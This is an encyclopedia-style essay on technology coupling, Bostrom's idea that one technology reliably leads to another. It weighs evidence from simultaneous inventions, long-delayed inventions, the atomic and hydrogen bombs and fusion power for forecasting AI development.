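# Technology coupling: when one technology's development reliably brings another, and its use in forecasting AI

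## What it means for two technologies to be coupled

Two technologies are coupled when developing one reliably leads to the other after a roughly predictable time. This can happen because one technology needs the other, or because one is the obvious thing to build once the other exists. Forecasters have looked for such lags since about 1960, mostly hoping to predict the date of one invention from the date of another. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have also used the idea to warn that people who hasten a technology they think is safe may bring about something else as well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term to that debate in *Superintelligence* (2014), crediting it to Carl Shulman.

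His argument relies on distinguishing several kinds of machine intelligence. Human-level AI can do nearly every intellectual task that a skilled person can. The expert surveys that Bostrom cites define it less strictly, as a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, so a program that excels only at chess does not qualify.

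A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. To make one, engineers would scan a preserved brain slice by slice, reconstruct its network of neurons from the images and run the result on a powerful computer. They would not need to know how thought works. Neuromorphic AI borrows working principles from the brain without copying any particular brain, and it need not involve the processors sold as neuromorphic chips. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, distinguishes both from AI that engineers build from the ground up, which Bostrom calls synthetic. The border between an emulation and a neuromorphic AI is a little blurred. Bostrom would draw it according to whether the system reproduces the values, or the full range of mental tendencies, of an individual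 or a generic human being.

In chapter 14 of the book, Bostrom defined a coupling as "a predictable timing relationship" between two technologies, such that developing one has "a robust tendency" to lead to the other, which may be "a necessary precursor" or "an obvious and irresistible application or subsequent step". He used the concept to argue that funding research on emulation could backfire, even if emulations would be much easier to control than AI and it would therefore be better if they came first. The research might yield neuromorphic AI before any emulation worked, and he thought neuromorphic AI was probably less safe than either emulation or synthetic AI. A funder who aimed for the best outcome would then get the worst, while one who funded synthetic AI might at least have got the second best. This qualifies his principle of differential technology development, the attempt to change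 the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. The concept of coupling doesn't depend on the example of emulation, which some now consider less important. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a recent post, argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work.

### Two inferences in one definition

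Let A be the earlier technology and B the later one. In the definition, "lead to" covers both B leading to A and A leading to B. When A is a necessary precursor, someone who sets out to build B has to develop A first. When B is an irresistible application, it follows once someone builds A, even if they never had B in mind. These two inferences support different forecasts.

A telescope requires a way of making clear glass, an example Anders Sandberg gives in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter on steering the order of inventions. In a world without clear glass, a patron who paid for a telescope would get clear glass first or nothing, so the telescope cannot come earlier than clear glass. But an observer who has just seen the first clear glass learns very little about when telescopes will come. Glassmakers have other reasons to want clear glass, such as windows and drinking vessels,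 and somebody must still learn to grind good lenses and think of putting two of them in line.

People can sometimes see a dependence of this kind long in advance. Sandberg notes that in 1714 Emanuel Swedenborg observed that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor with enough force for its weight. Swedenborg was right that the motor had to come first, but he had no way to work out from this when the aeroplane would arrive, which was nearly two centuries later.

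A necessary precursor may be a type of component rather than a particular one. Computers need switching components, but relays, vacuum tubes and transistors can all do the switching, as Sandberg points out, so the transistor is not a necessary precursor of the computer. A forecaster who thought it was would have set the earliest date for computers too late.

The electric railway illustrates the inference from A to B. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes researchers who collected parallel discoveries and inventions from 1420 to 1901 and asked whether railways and electric motors had made the electric railway inevitable. They counted at least six men (Davidson, Jacobi, Lilly, Davenport, Page and Hall) who claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. If that is right, the arrival of a usable electric motor in a country that already has railways shows that an electric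 train is near. Many engineers know both parts and can see the reward, so the invention does not depend on any one of them.

Six claimants are fair evidence that the step was obvious at the time, but we can't infer much from them about how often obvious steps get taken. The researchers collected only inventions that more than one person had made, which excludes any promising next steps that everybody neglected.

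An electric railway also needs an electric motor, so both inferences hold for this pair, which is perhaps why they are so easy to confuse. But either can hold without the other. Clear glass was necessary for the telescope but did not make it imminent. And B may follow quickly from A even though A was only one way of reaching it, in which case a ban on A would not prevent B permanently.

Bostrom's own example uses the two inferences one after the other. The first, about precursors, is that work on emulation would have to produce much better models of the brain's circuits. The second, about applications, is that anybody who had those models would find it hard to resist using them to build neuromorphic AI. Emulation does not itself require neuromorphic AI, so the argument needs both inferences, and evidence for the first does not support the second.

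### The lag, and what makes a coupling strong

The lag is the time between the arrival of the first technology and the arrival of the second. If A arrives at time T_A and B at time T_B, the lag is

L = T_B − T_A.

If A is only a necessary precursor to B, then L can't be negative, but B could still arrive a year after A, a thousand years after, or never. Calling B an irresistible application of A is a much stronger claim, because it means L is probably short.

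Dating the arrival of either technology requires a definition of arrival. On his blog, The Technium, Kelly separates two senses in which people call a technology inevitable. In the weaker sense, the invention only has to exist once. His example is the picture phone. When he wrote, he and his family could make free video calls to his daughter in China, but such calls had not become the standard way of communicating, even in his own household. Video calls have since become ordinary. The lag to the picture phone would therefore be very different if measured to common use rather than to the first working device.

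The choice can even determine whether A counts as a precursor. Bostrom remarks that the Internet required hardware good enough for the mass production of cheap personal computers, which is true of the Internet as a mass medium. But research institutions were networking their computers well before households owned any, so cheap personal computers were not a precursor to the early networks.

Once the two events are defined, a coupling is strong to the extent that B is likely once A exists, B is unlikely without A, and the lag between them varies little from case to case.

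The arrival of technology A is a warning of technology B only if B is likely given A. "Likely" has to mean likely within a stated period, since a forecaster who allows unlimited time can call almost any feasible invention likely.

If B is likely even without A, then A is a poor indicator of B, and controlling A is even less useful because it would delay B little or not at all. People who believe two technologies are coupled are most likely to overlook the condition that B must be unlikely without A, because a history in which B followed A looks the same whether or not B depended on A.

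The last condition is that the lag before B arrives is predictable. Two couplings can have the same average lag of ten years, even if the lag ranges from eight to twelve years in one and from one to sixty in the other. B may be equally certain to arrive in both cases, but people can plan around its arrival only in the first. Estimating this range from a handful of historical cases is a separate problem.

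A bare precursor relation, such as that between clear glass and the telescope, meets only the second condition. Bostrom's leading example, emulation and neuromorphic AI, does not clearly meet his definition either. He calls the degree of coupling between them debatable, and he gives no number of years, although his definition asks for predictable timing. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to his book, says that people who try to build emulations may get neuromorphic AI. A mere possibility can be reason enough for a funder to hesitate if the unwanted result is bad enough, but it is too weak a basis for predicting when a technology will arrive.

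### Relations that resemble coupling

Two technologies may arrive together because they share a cause, without being coupled to each other. Bostrom expected that a push toward brain emulation would boost neuroscience more generally, and so might speed up lie detection, techniques for manipulating people's minds, cognitive enhancement and various medical advances. He lists these among further couplings, which is a reasonable term for the link between the push and each result, but not for the links among the results. Lie detectors and cognitive enhancers might well arrive in the same decade, but banning the detectors would have little effect on the development of the enhancers.

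When two technologies share a common cause, a forecaster can still treat one as a sign of the other, since good lie detectors would suggest that the underlying science had advanced. But it would be a mistake to assume that advancing one would advance the other. The common cause can't be taken for granted either. Bostrom adds in a note that funding emulation might give neuroscience no net boost if all the money came from the ordinary neuroscience budget, unless the narrower focus happened to be a better way to spend it.

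Other pairs of technologies are merely more useful together. Radio makes telephones mobile, to take another of Sandberg's examples, and computers allow programmable control of anything that responds to an electrical signal. But the telephone worked over wires, and radio had uses that didn't involve telephones, so nobody could have inferred the date of either from the other. The mobile phone, which combines them, depends on both as precursors.

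Couplings can change over time because people use combinations of technologies as parts of further inventions. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) treats this as a recursive process, in which the output becomes part of the input. Each new technology changes the chances of others, so a forecaster has to make a series of predictions, each depending on the one before, while the number of possible components keeps growing. The paper gives this as part of the reason long-range technological forecasts have a poor record. Lists of couplings also go out of date, because a pair that is merely convenient now can become a real dependence once enough people have built on the combination.

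The technological completion conjecture is even easier to mistake for coupling, since it is also a claim that some inventions are bound to come. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed that if research and development do not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. In his later book, he compares this to pouring sand into a large but finite box. Where the sand lands determines where it piles up, but if the pouring continues, the whole box fills. In his view, neglected capabilities do not stay out of reach, because researchers come upon an indirect route, or instruments and general understanding improve until even a tiny effort along the direct route succeeds.

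The conjecture could be false. Bostrom allows that some physically possible capability might be too hard to reach however long people tried, or that people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even if research continued. Sandberg adds that, strictly speaking, not everything doable can be done, because resources and time are finite while the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components. Even some fairly simple machines must therefore remain unbuilt. He considers this objection uninteresting, because what matters is whether an advanced civilisation could reach any significant capability it wanted.

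Path dependence, the tendency of early choices to shape later ones, raises a more serious doubt. *Are Technologies Inevitable* argues that the space of possible technologies is very large, that people explore it haphazardly, and that whatever gets an early lead, often by accident, tends to keep it. The essay also considers the possibility that the useful part of this space is small, in which case its overall size may not matter much.

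The conjecture implies nothing about the order or timing of technologies, however that dispute is resolved. Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical calculating machine in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991, although Sandberg notes that workshops in Babbage's day could probably have met the required tolerances. The conjecture is as consistent with a capability arriving some 170 years late as with one arriving within a year. Sandberg calls technologies that remain known but unbuilt "sleeping beauties", and gives semaphore systems for long-distance signalling as another example.

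The conjecture also leaves open the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and he thinks the reverse order would have spared the New World its massive pandemics. Both histories end with ships and vaccines, so both fit the conjecture. A coupling between the two would have been a reason to expect one order over the other.

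## Necessary precursors and how long inventions wait after them

A necessary precursor sets no limit on how long the later technology may take to follow, and the usual wait can look very short or very long depending on which historical cases one considers. Inventors have often arrived at the same device within months of one another, which suggests that the last precursor it needed had only recently become available. Other devices appeared centuries after someone could have made them.

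### How one technology comes to depend on another

Sandberg distinguishes dependence from modification and substitution. A telegraph depends on electricity because it can't be built without it. Radio modified the telephone by making it mobile, but telephones can be built without radio. Substitution matters when looking for precursors because it can end a dependence. Soon after 1840, petroleum products replaced whale oil, and good lamps no longer required whaling.

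The economist Brian Arthur explained in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) why technologies so commonly depend on earlier ones. In his account, new technologies come from combining existing ones. Every technology is made of components that are themselves technologies, made of smaller components in turn, and the most basic components each use a natural effect.

Arthur and Wolfgang Polak had already tried out this idea in a computer model published in 2006. Their program started with simple logic gates and wired parts together at random. Whenever a circuit met one of a list of needs, the program kept it as a part for later circuits. It eventually produced complicated circuits, but only by first producing simpler ones that met needs of their own. If real technology works the same way, a precursor usually has to be worth building for its own sake, before anybody knows what it will lead to.

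In *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* (The Roots of Progress, 2022), Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of progress, listed four kinds of technical prerequisite that an invention may have to wait for: scientific foundations, components, materials and manufacturing techniques. For instance, skyscrapers needed cheap steel girders, and the bicycle probably needed machining precise enough for its chains and sprockets.

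Inventions depend on scientific understanding less often than one might expect. The economic historian Joel Mokyr calls the knowledge of nature on which a technique relies its "epistemic base", and his *King Kong and Cold Fusion* (2001) gives examples in which this base was very narrow. People smelted iron without metallurgy. Nicolas Appert discovered how to can food in 1795 without knowing that bacteria spoil it, so canners overheated the food, and it remained unappetising until Pasteur's time. The builders of the first steam engines knew no thermodynamics, but they did need to know that the atmosphere exerts pressure and that condensing steam leaves a vacuum. In Mokyr's view, a narrow base may be enough for an invention, but it makes the invention hard to improve. Some knowledge is still essential. For example, a society that knew nothing of electricity could not have built a generator.

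### Powered flight

The aeroplane is a natural test case because people knew what was missing long before it was built. *Swedenborg's flying saucer* (Hart, 2016) dates Swedenborg's interest in flight to a letter of 8 September 1714, which listed a flying chariot among 14 inventions he had under way. In an article published anonymously in 1716, he wrote that flight "requires greater force and less weight than exists in the human body" (translation in On Verticality's *Emanuel Swedenborg’s Glider Sketch*). He had identified the need for more power but did not foresee the engine, and thought a strong spiral spring might supply the force.

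A flying machine needed light, strong materials as well as power. *Documents Concerning the Life and Character of Emanuel Swedenborg* includes a letter, apparently a reply from the engineer Christopher Polhem, about how bodies eventually become too large to support themselves. Birds have unusually light and strong feathers, sinews and bones, and nobody had comparable materials for a machine that could carry a person.

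Progress toward an engine light enough for powered flight was uneven. In *On Aerial Navigation*, written in 1809, George Cayley used second-hand figures from another engineer to describe an engine that burned oil of tar and need not weigh more than 50 pounds for one horsepower. Its developers had abandoned it because it cost about eight times as much to run as a steam engine of the same power. In mines and mills, the cost of fuel mattered far more than the weight of the engine, so few people other than would-be aviators had a reason to pursue such an engine. In 1868 John Stringfellow exhibited a small steam engine that weighed 13 pounds and was rated at about one horsepower. Nikolaus Otto built his four-stroke engine in 1876, and Gottlieb Daimler had a light petrol engine by 1885. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903 with a petrol engine that produced about 12 horsepower and weighed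 about 180 pounds.

The lag therefore depends on which engine counts as the precursor: 35 years from Stringfellow's, 27 from Otto's, 18 from Daimler's, and less than a year from the Wrights' own, which their mechanic built in early 1903 because they couldn't buy a suitable one. The last figure is the least useful, since the brothers had the engine made for an aircraft they had already largely worked out.

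The engine was not the only obstacle by then. Samuel Langley's rival aircraft crashed into the Potomac twice in late 1903, although its engine produced about 52 horsepower and weighed about 200 pounds, giving it several times as much power per pound as the Wrights' engine. The Wrights had spent years learning to control gliders and testing wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Someone who looked only at engines would have expected Langley to succeed. Even the petrol engine may not have been strictly necessary, because Langley had flown unpiloted steam-powered models in 1896. The necessary precursors were probably a lightweight engine of any kind and a way to steer.

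### What simultaneous inventions show

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas counted the six inventors of the electric railway. Their 1922 paper, "Are Inventions Inevitable?", listed 148 cases in which people had independently made the same discovery or invention. According to Heleo, they expected further research to extend the list considerably. Ogburn thought the existing culture supplies the materials and concepts an inventor draws on. The psychologist Floyd Allport summarised this thesis in *Social Change*, a 1924 review of Ogburn's work, by calling culture the "mother of invention".

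The sociologist Robert Merton found 261 examples of simultaneous discovery in 1961. He also observed that people had been independently noticing the pattern since at least the early 19th century. Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas by arguing that even discoveries made by one person would soon have been made by others. On his account, scientists often drop a line of work when they see that somebody else is ahead, so many potential duplicates are never recorded. That is plausible, but it makes his claim difficult to refute, because he can attribute any missing duplicate to researchers who gave up.

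The most famous case is the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both went to the patent office on 14 February 1876, a few hours apart. Kelly, in *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009), says Gray arrived first, while Brian Potter, in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), says Bell did. Kelly adds that at least three other people had made working models years earlier. One of them, Antonio Meucci, was too poor to renew his patent filing in 1874. The world would evidently have had telephones without Bell. It is less clear how close Gray came to a finished invention, and Potter could not decide whether to class his work as a serious attempt or only a description.

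Such judgments affect every count, and social scientists have argued for decades about what makes two ideas the same, as INSEAD Knowledge recounts. Potter dealt with the problem by separating descriptions of a workable idea, serious attempts to build it, and successes or near-successes. He took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia list and looked for rivals to each. He found some kind of multiple effort for 105, and multiple successes or near-successes for 72. The rate varied little with the kind of invention. He tried to exclude copies, such as Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber, which Hancock developed after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But Potter often had to trust the existing literature on whether two inventors had worked independently.

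Potter's figures are good evidence that most major inventions of the period did not depend on one exceptional person. But his list, like Ogburn and Thomas's, covers only things that somebody invented. Estimating how often an invention follows once its prerequisites exist would require a list of things that had become possible, including those nobody made.

A statistical result that Kelly cites in favour of inevitability illustrates the difficulty. The psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists into 1,546 cases and compared how many had two discoverers, three, four and so on. The numbers fitted a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when many people each have a small chance of success. In such a distribution, if possible inventions have μ independent inventors on average, the share with exactly k inventors is

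P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ) / k!

If μ were 1, for example, about 26% of possible inventions would have two or more inventors, 37% would have one and 37% would have none. An investigator could compile a long list of duplicates from the 26% and never learn about the inventions nobody made. So the same process that produces many duplicates can also leave many opportunities unused. The real share with no inventor might be much smaller or larger, since possible inventions surely differ in how many people they attract, and we cannot determine that share from data on successes.

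### Whether somebody else would have done it

In *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, makes the related objection that the famous lists show only that duplication is possible. He also collects studies that try to measure how common it is.

In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics. Of those who answered, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had already happened with their current project. If researchers are halfway through a project on average, the chance of losing the race on any one project is about 2.5%. Hill and Stein obtained a similar figure from structural biology, where researchers deposit their protein models in a confidential database before publication, so the losing team leaves a record too. Between 1999 and 2017, about 2.9% of proteins had more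 than one independent discoverer.

Painter and colleagues found 3,488 technical words that entered the literature on evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and stayed in use. Of these, 197 (5.6%) appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks 2–3% is more realistic, because some of those papers may have had the same author. Disputes at the US patent office imply a rate of only about 0.02%.

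Clancy uses these figures to estimate how long the world would wait if a discoverer gave up. If the chance that someone else publishes the idea is p each year, and p stays constant, the probability that nobody has published it after n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 2–3%, there is a 54–67% chance that the idea is still missing after 20 years, but if p is 10%, the chance is 12%. The result depends heavily on p, which is probably much higher for ideas that look important. In the protein data, papers on structures with several discoverers received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others, and the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of technology is robust but its branches and twigs are not.

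That would explain why Potter, who looked only at inventions that had become famous, found duplicates for more than half of them, while the studies of ordinary papers found duplicates for a few per cent. It would also mean fewer duplicates for ideas that seemed unimportant at first, because few people would have been looking for them. Potter doubts that the difference is large, because his list included some inventions whose value became clear only later and duplicates were still common overall. But he did not calculate a separate rate for those inventions.

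Wars provide another kind of evidence because they cut researchers off from each other's findings. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied the split between the Allied and Central Powers in the First World War, when citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% from their prewar level. The titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended. The two groups had begun with much the same knowledge, so the available prerequisites did not by themselves determine what people worked on next. After the Cold War, the mathematician Persi Diaconis similarly learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on the kind of problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He had already asked everyone in America who might have been able to help. Both cases concern academic research over a few years or decades, so neither shows that a major technology would have gone uninvented.

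### Inventions that waited

Potter has also tried to measure these waits, in an essay whose results are reproduced in (Roughly) Daily. He used the AI model Claude to estimate when each major invention first became plausible and when it became straightforward. Of the 166 inventions dated, 90% appeared within 50 years of becoming straightforward, and 64% within 50 years of becoming plausible. Another 30 came more than a century after becoming plausible, including eight that came more than a thousand years after. The waits became shorter over time. All 60 inventions made after 1900 appeared within 50 years of becoming straightforward, and three-quarters appeared within 10.

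Potter describes these dates as an AI's best guess. A model with information about when something was invented may also place the earliest possible date too close to the actual one. The sample again contains only successes. It leaves out any invention that became possible in 1900 but still hasn't been made, even though the wait for it is already longer than for any listed invention that became possible that year.

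Crawford's essay offers a test for long waits. He counts the wait only from when an invention is both technically possible and sellable at a price somebody will pay. He then allows time for people to have the idea, find the resources and get the invention to work. A long wait might therefore come from a hidden prerequisite, weak demand or the lack of the idea, and the explanation differs among four well-known cases.

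Bernard Sadow patented a wheeled suitcase in 1972, thousands of years after people had both wheels and luggage. Crawford thinks the delay needs little explanation because wheeled suitcases are a niche product. Weak demand seems the best explanation. Wheels on a suitcase help little until its owner has to move it a long way over smooth floors without a porter, and large airports made that common only in the 20th century. Lack of the idea is a poor explanation, because others had patented wheeled luggage carriers decades earlier and department stores at first turned Sadow down.

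The manned hot-air balloon is harder to explain. Small paper lanterns that rose on hot air reportedly existed in China before AD 200, but nobody flew in a balloon until 1783. A balloon needs only cloth or paper, a fire and a lot of sewing. Making it bigger helps, because lift grows with volume while the weight of the envelope grows roughly with its surface area. Demand was uncertain because balloons cannot be steered, but the French army was using one for observation by 1794, so earlier armies might have wanted them too. According to Mokyr, Roger Bacon insisted in the 13th century that hot-air balloons were possible. The most likely explanation is that hardly anyone who had the idea also had the money and confidence to try it at full size. Cheaper cloth may have helped.

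The chemist Humphry Davy suggested in 1800 that nitrous oxide might be useful in surgery, and the Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishu operated under general anaesthesia in 1804, though Japan's isolation kept his success from spreading. Mokyr is therefore not quite right to list anaesthesia among techniques that were within people's reach but "simply never occurred to anyone" until the mid-19th century. Chemists had known of ether since the 16th century, but it became established in surgery only after a public demonstration in 1846. Part of the delay came from the danger of testing. Potter reports that Hanaoka crippled his mother and blinded his wife while working out the dose. Medical inventions had the longest waits in Potter's data, and the risk to patients is a plausible reason.

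Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys, but archaeologists have found no wheeled carts anywhere in the Americas from before European contact. Mexico lacked a prerequisite, oxen or horses to pull a cart, but this usual explanation cannot be the whole one. Kelly notes that the Americas also lacked the potter's wheel and the rotating millstone, which people can turn by hand. Wheelbarrows need no animals either, yet Europeans had carts for roughly four thousand years before they had wheelbarrows, which Mokyr dates to the Middle Ages. Getting from one use of the wheel to another was evidently much less obvious than it looks now.

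Hidden prerequisites explain some apparent delays. Crawford used to wonder why navies did not signal with flags before the late 1700s. The historian Anton Howes pointed out that ships first needed telescopes to make out the flags at a distance. The hypodermic needle probably had to wait for a drug worth injecting, such as morphine. A lack of demand can be just as easy to overlook. Potter suggests that barbed wire, another of Mokyr's examples of an idea that occurred to nobody, had little use until people wanted to enclose very large areas of grazing land. He found no such explanation for the safety pin's delay.

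Crawford says he cannot immediately think of a delay that his model leaves unexplained. One of his readers replied that a model is hard to falsify if it can always use social context to explain a delay. The objection is fair, particularly because he considers waits of several decades normal in the 18th and 19th centuries, and waits of centuries normal before that. His explanations can be tested only when they have other consequences. For example, if a lack of draft animals kept the wheel out of use, people should still have used it for tasks that need no animals, and they didn't.

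### Inevitability and contingency

Kelly argues that when the supporting technologies are in place, the next step will emerge "as if on cue". He applies this only to the general idea of an invention, so he considers the incandescent bulb inevitable but not Edison's carbonised bamboo filament. He cites a history that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. The restriction makes his claim more believable but less informative, because almost any invention is inevitable if described vaguely enough. Forecasters usually want to know when a particular version will work well enough to matter.

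Mokyr accepts that inventors are often replaceable but denies that this makes the invention inevitable. Every invention depends on a state of knowledge, and the knowledge itself might never have arisen. He expresses this with conditional probabilities. If B is an invention and K the knowledge behind it, then

P(B) = P(B | K) P(K) + P(B | not K) P(not K).

Simultaneous inventions are evidence only that P(B | K), the probability of an invention B given its precursor K, was high. Suppose it was 90%, K had only a 10% chance of arising, and B was impossible without K. Then B had a 9% chance overall, even though several people may have invented it at once after K arose. Bell, Gray and Meucci all drew on the same European science of electricity, so their agreement is not evidence about whether another civilisation would have developed that science. Mokyr thinks that without the West, humanity would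 probably never have had digital computers or antibiotics. He cannot test this judgment directly, because history happened only once.

Kelly's best reply is evidence from regions that did not share their knowledge. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that arose independently in Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia and Australia. Kelly found that the order in which they appeared had a correlation of 0.93 among the three regions, and 0.85 when he added the Americas. People on separate continents evidently took many of the same steps in a similar order.

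Some of that order reflects dependence, because nobody can make an axe before mastering blades or woven cloth before thread. Kelly notes other regularities with no obvious cause, such as pottery always preceding metalwork, though experience with a potter's kiln is useful for smelting ore later. The sample has the same flaw as the lists of simultaneous inventions, because it includes only innovations that arose in all three regions. Only 22 of the 53 also appeared in the Americas. Regions can also share the same order but have very different waits between steps. These data support the existence of necessary precursors better than they support the claim that the next step follows after a predictable wait.

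The two positions are closer on the question that matters for coupling, which is how likely technology B is once A exists. Mokyr agrees that this chance can be high. The positions differ more as the chain gets longer. Mokyr calculates that if each of ten successive steps has a 95% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only a 60% chance. He thinks Otto's engine of 1876 was a plausible next step from the thermodynamics of the mid-19th century, but doubts that anyone could call it that given only what Roger Bacon knew.

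## Irresistible applications and those that never came

Some technologies looked like the obvious next step at the time, and engineers built them within a few years. Others looked just as obvious but still don't exist decades later. Judging how far to rely on Bostrom's phrase "obvious and irresistible" requires looking at both groups.

### What makes an application hard to resist

An application is hard to resist when the reward is large, the remaining work is cheap, many people or states could do it, and each fears that a rival will do it first.

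The number of capable groups matters more than one might expect. Suppose n groups could build B, and each independently has a probability p of doing so in a given year. The probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 20 groups and a p of 5%, the chance that at least one group goes ahead is 64% a year. An application can therefore be likely to arrive even when each group is very likely to abstain. But the formula assumes that the groups decide independently, and often they don't. A law or a shared professional norm can lower p for all of them at once. If p falls to 0.5%, the yearly chance drops to about 10%.

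Fear of a rival raises p, because a government that would be content to do without a weapon may still build it to avoid being the only one that lacks it.

The table lists seven applications that people foresaw. The last two rows come from Sandberg's survey of attempts to ban technologies.

| Earlier technology | Expected application | Outcome | What made or broke the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission (December 1938) | Atomic bomb | First test in July 1945, after 6.6 years | War and fear of Germany |
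| Atomic bomb (July 1945) | Hydrogen bomb | First test in November 1952, after 7.3 years | Fear of the Soviet Union |
| Hydrogen bomb (November 1952) | Fusion power | No power plant after 74 years | Physics, and the cost of overcoming it |
| Cloned sheep (July 1996) | Cloned human baby | No confirmed case after 30 years | Low demand, with prohibition and medical risk |
| CRISPR gene editing (June 2012) | Edited babies | Announced in November 2018, after 6.4 years | One scientist willing to defy the rules |
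| Laser (1960) | Blinding weapon | Treaty ban in 1995, before use in battle | Prohibition, helped by low demand |
| Cloud seeding (1946) | Weather as a weapon | Nothing militarily useful after 80 years | Physics |

### The two bombs

Scientists speculated about atomic energy for decades before anyone knew how to release it. Frederick Soddy warned in 1903 that the earth was a storehouse of explosives awaiting a detonator, while Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of using the energy as "moonshine" in 1933. Neither man could have given a useful date for a bomb, because nuclear fission, the process that would make one possible, was still unknown. The Nuclear Museum dates the discovery of fission to 21 December 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Germany.

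*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces how people reacted over the following year. The idea of a fission explosive was in print by 11 February 1939, but most physicists thought a bomb too remote to matter in the coming war. In April, Niels Bohr told colleagues at Princeton that it would take "the entire efforts of a country" to make one, because a bomb needed so much uranium-235, a rare form of the metal that is very hard to separate. Contemporaries saw the application at once but overestimated how long it would take to develop.

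Leo Szilard tried to keep the key results out of print. He and his allies won over several laboratories and the editor of the *Physical Review*, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. Its paper of 22 April reported that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons, which made a chain reaction look plausible. Within a week a British minister had asked colleagues to obtain Belgium's uranium, and German officials had decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. The physicist and novelist C. P. Snow argued on the eve of the war that there was no secret to keep because every large laboratory would get the same results, and that it was therefore better for America to succeed before Germany did.

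As Badash and colleagues point out, the fear of Germany was stronger than the facts justified. Germany never came close to a bomb, so a rival evidently doesn't have to be near success to make others hurry. The remaining cost was also large. The US military put up $6,000 in early 1940, and the project eventually cost $2 billion. The historians suggest that events might have gone differently if anyone had foreseen that sum. British research had nearly lapsed when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in the spring of 1940 that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. The bomb would probably have taken longer in peacetime, though nobody can say how much longer.

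The hydrogen bomb is a better test of the word "irresistible", because well-placed people tried to stop it before it existed. A scientific panel had recommended studying thermonuclear reactions in June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, as Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, reminded the president in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. There was little urgency until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. According to a memorandum in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Commission then reviewed its whole programme and asked its scientific advisers about a "Super", or hydrogen bomb.

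Those advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All the members who signed opposed an all-out effort. Six of them, including the chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought nobody should ever build the weapon. They answered the argument about rivals by saying that American work would not deter the Soviet Union from building a Super, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough to retaliate if one was used. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop such weapons, and expected that outsiders could detect any test that broke it.

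Truman ordered the work to proceed in early 1950, and the United States tested a device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested its own thermonuclear bomb the following August, although the committee's majority had thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would have one within a decade. The American device was a refrigerated installation far too large for any bomber. The lag was about nine years, rather than seven, if it is measured to the 1954 American test of a weapon that an aircraft could carry.

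The president could overrule the advisers' refusal, and no American decision could bind the Soviet Union. But nobody tried the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, so the episode doesn't prove that restraint was hopeless.

### Fusion power

In August 1955, Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way "within the next two decades", according to *Fusion history beyond the fiascos*. TIME's *The Atomic Future* reports that some scientists found this highly optimistic, but Bhabha insisted he was being conservative. Amasa Bishop, who directed the American fusion programme, also hoped that hard work and some luck would produce a full-scale power-producing device "within the next decade or two", according to ITER's *When fusion was almost there*.

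Seventy-four years after the first hydrogen bomb test, no fusion plant supplies electricity. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, although the lasers had drawn far more than that from the grid. As of August 2026, no other machine had achieved net fusion energy, according to a post on the blog of Commonwealth Fusion Systems (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*). The company hopes its own machine, SPARC, will be next. Its chief executive said that month that SPARC was about 80% complete (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*), and the company was still building it in late November.

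Private fusion firms have raised almost $10 billion over the past decade, and several still promise commercial plants by the early 2030s, according to Gibney's *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (2026). One of them, Helion, plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) doubts that date. Other researchers told Gibney that large engineering problems remain and that only results from a working reactor can settle the matter.

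A physical obstacle has delayed fusion power, which governments and investors have wanted throughout and no country has banned. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to heat and compress its fuel, so its makers already had the most difficult component. A power plant cannot easily use an atomic bomb this way. It has to keep the fuel hot by some other means, using little enough energy that some is left to sell. The hydrogen bomb proved that people could start large fusion reactions, but developing it produced almost none of the equipment needed to control them.

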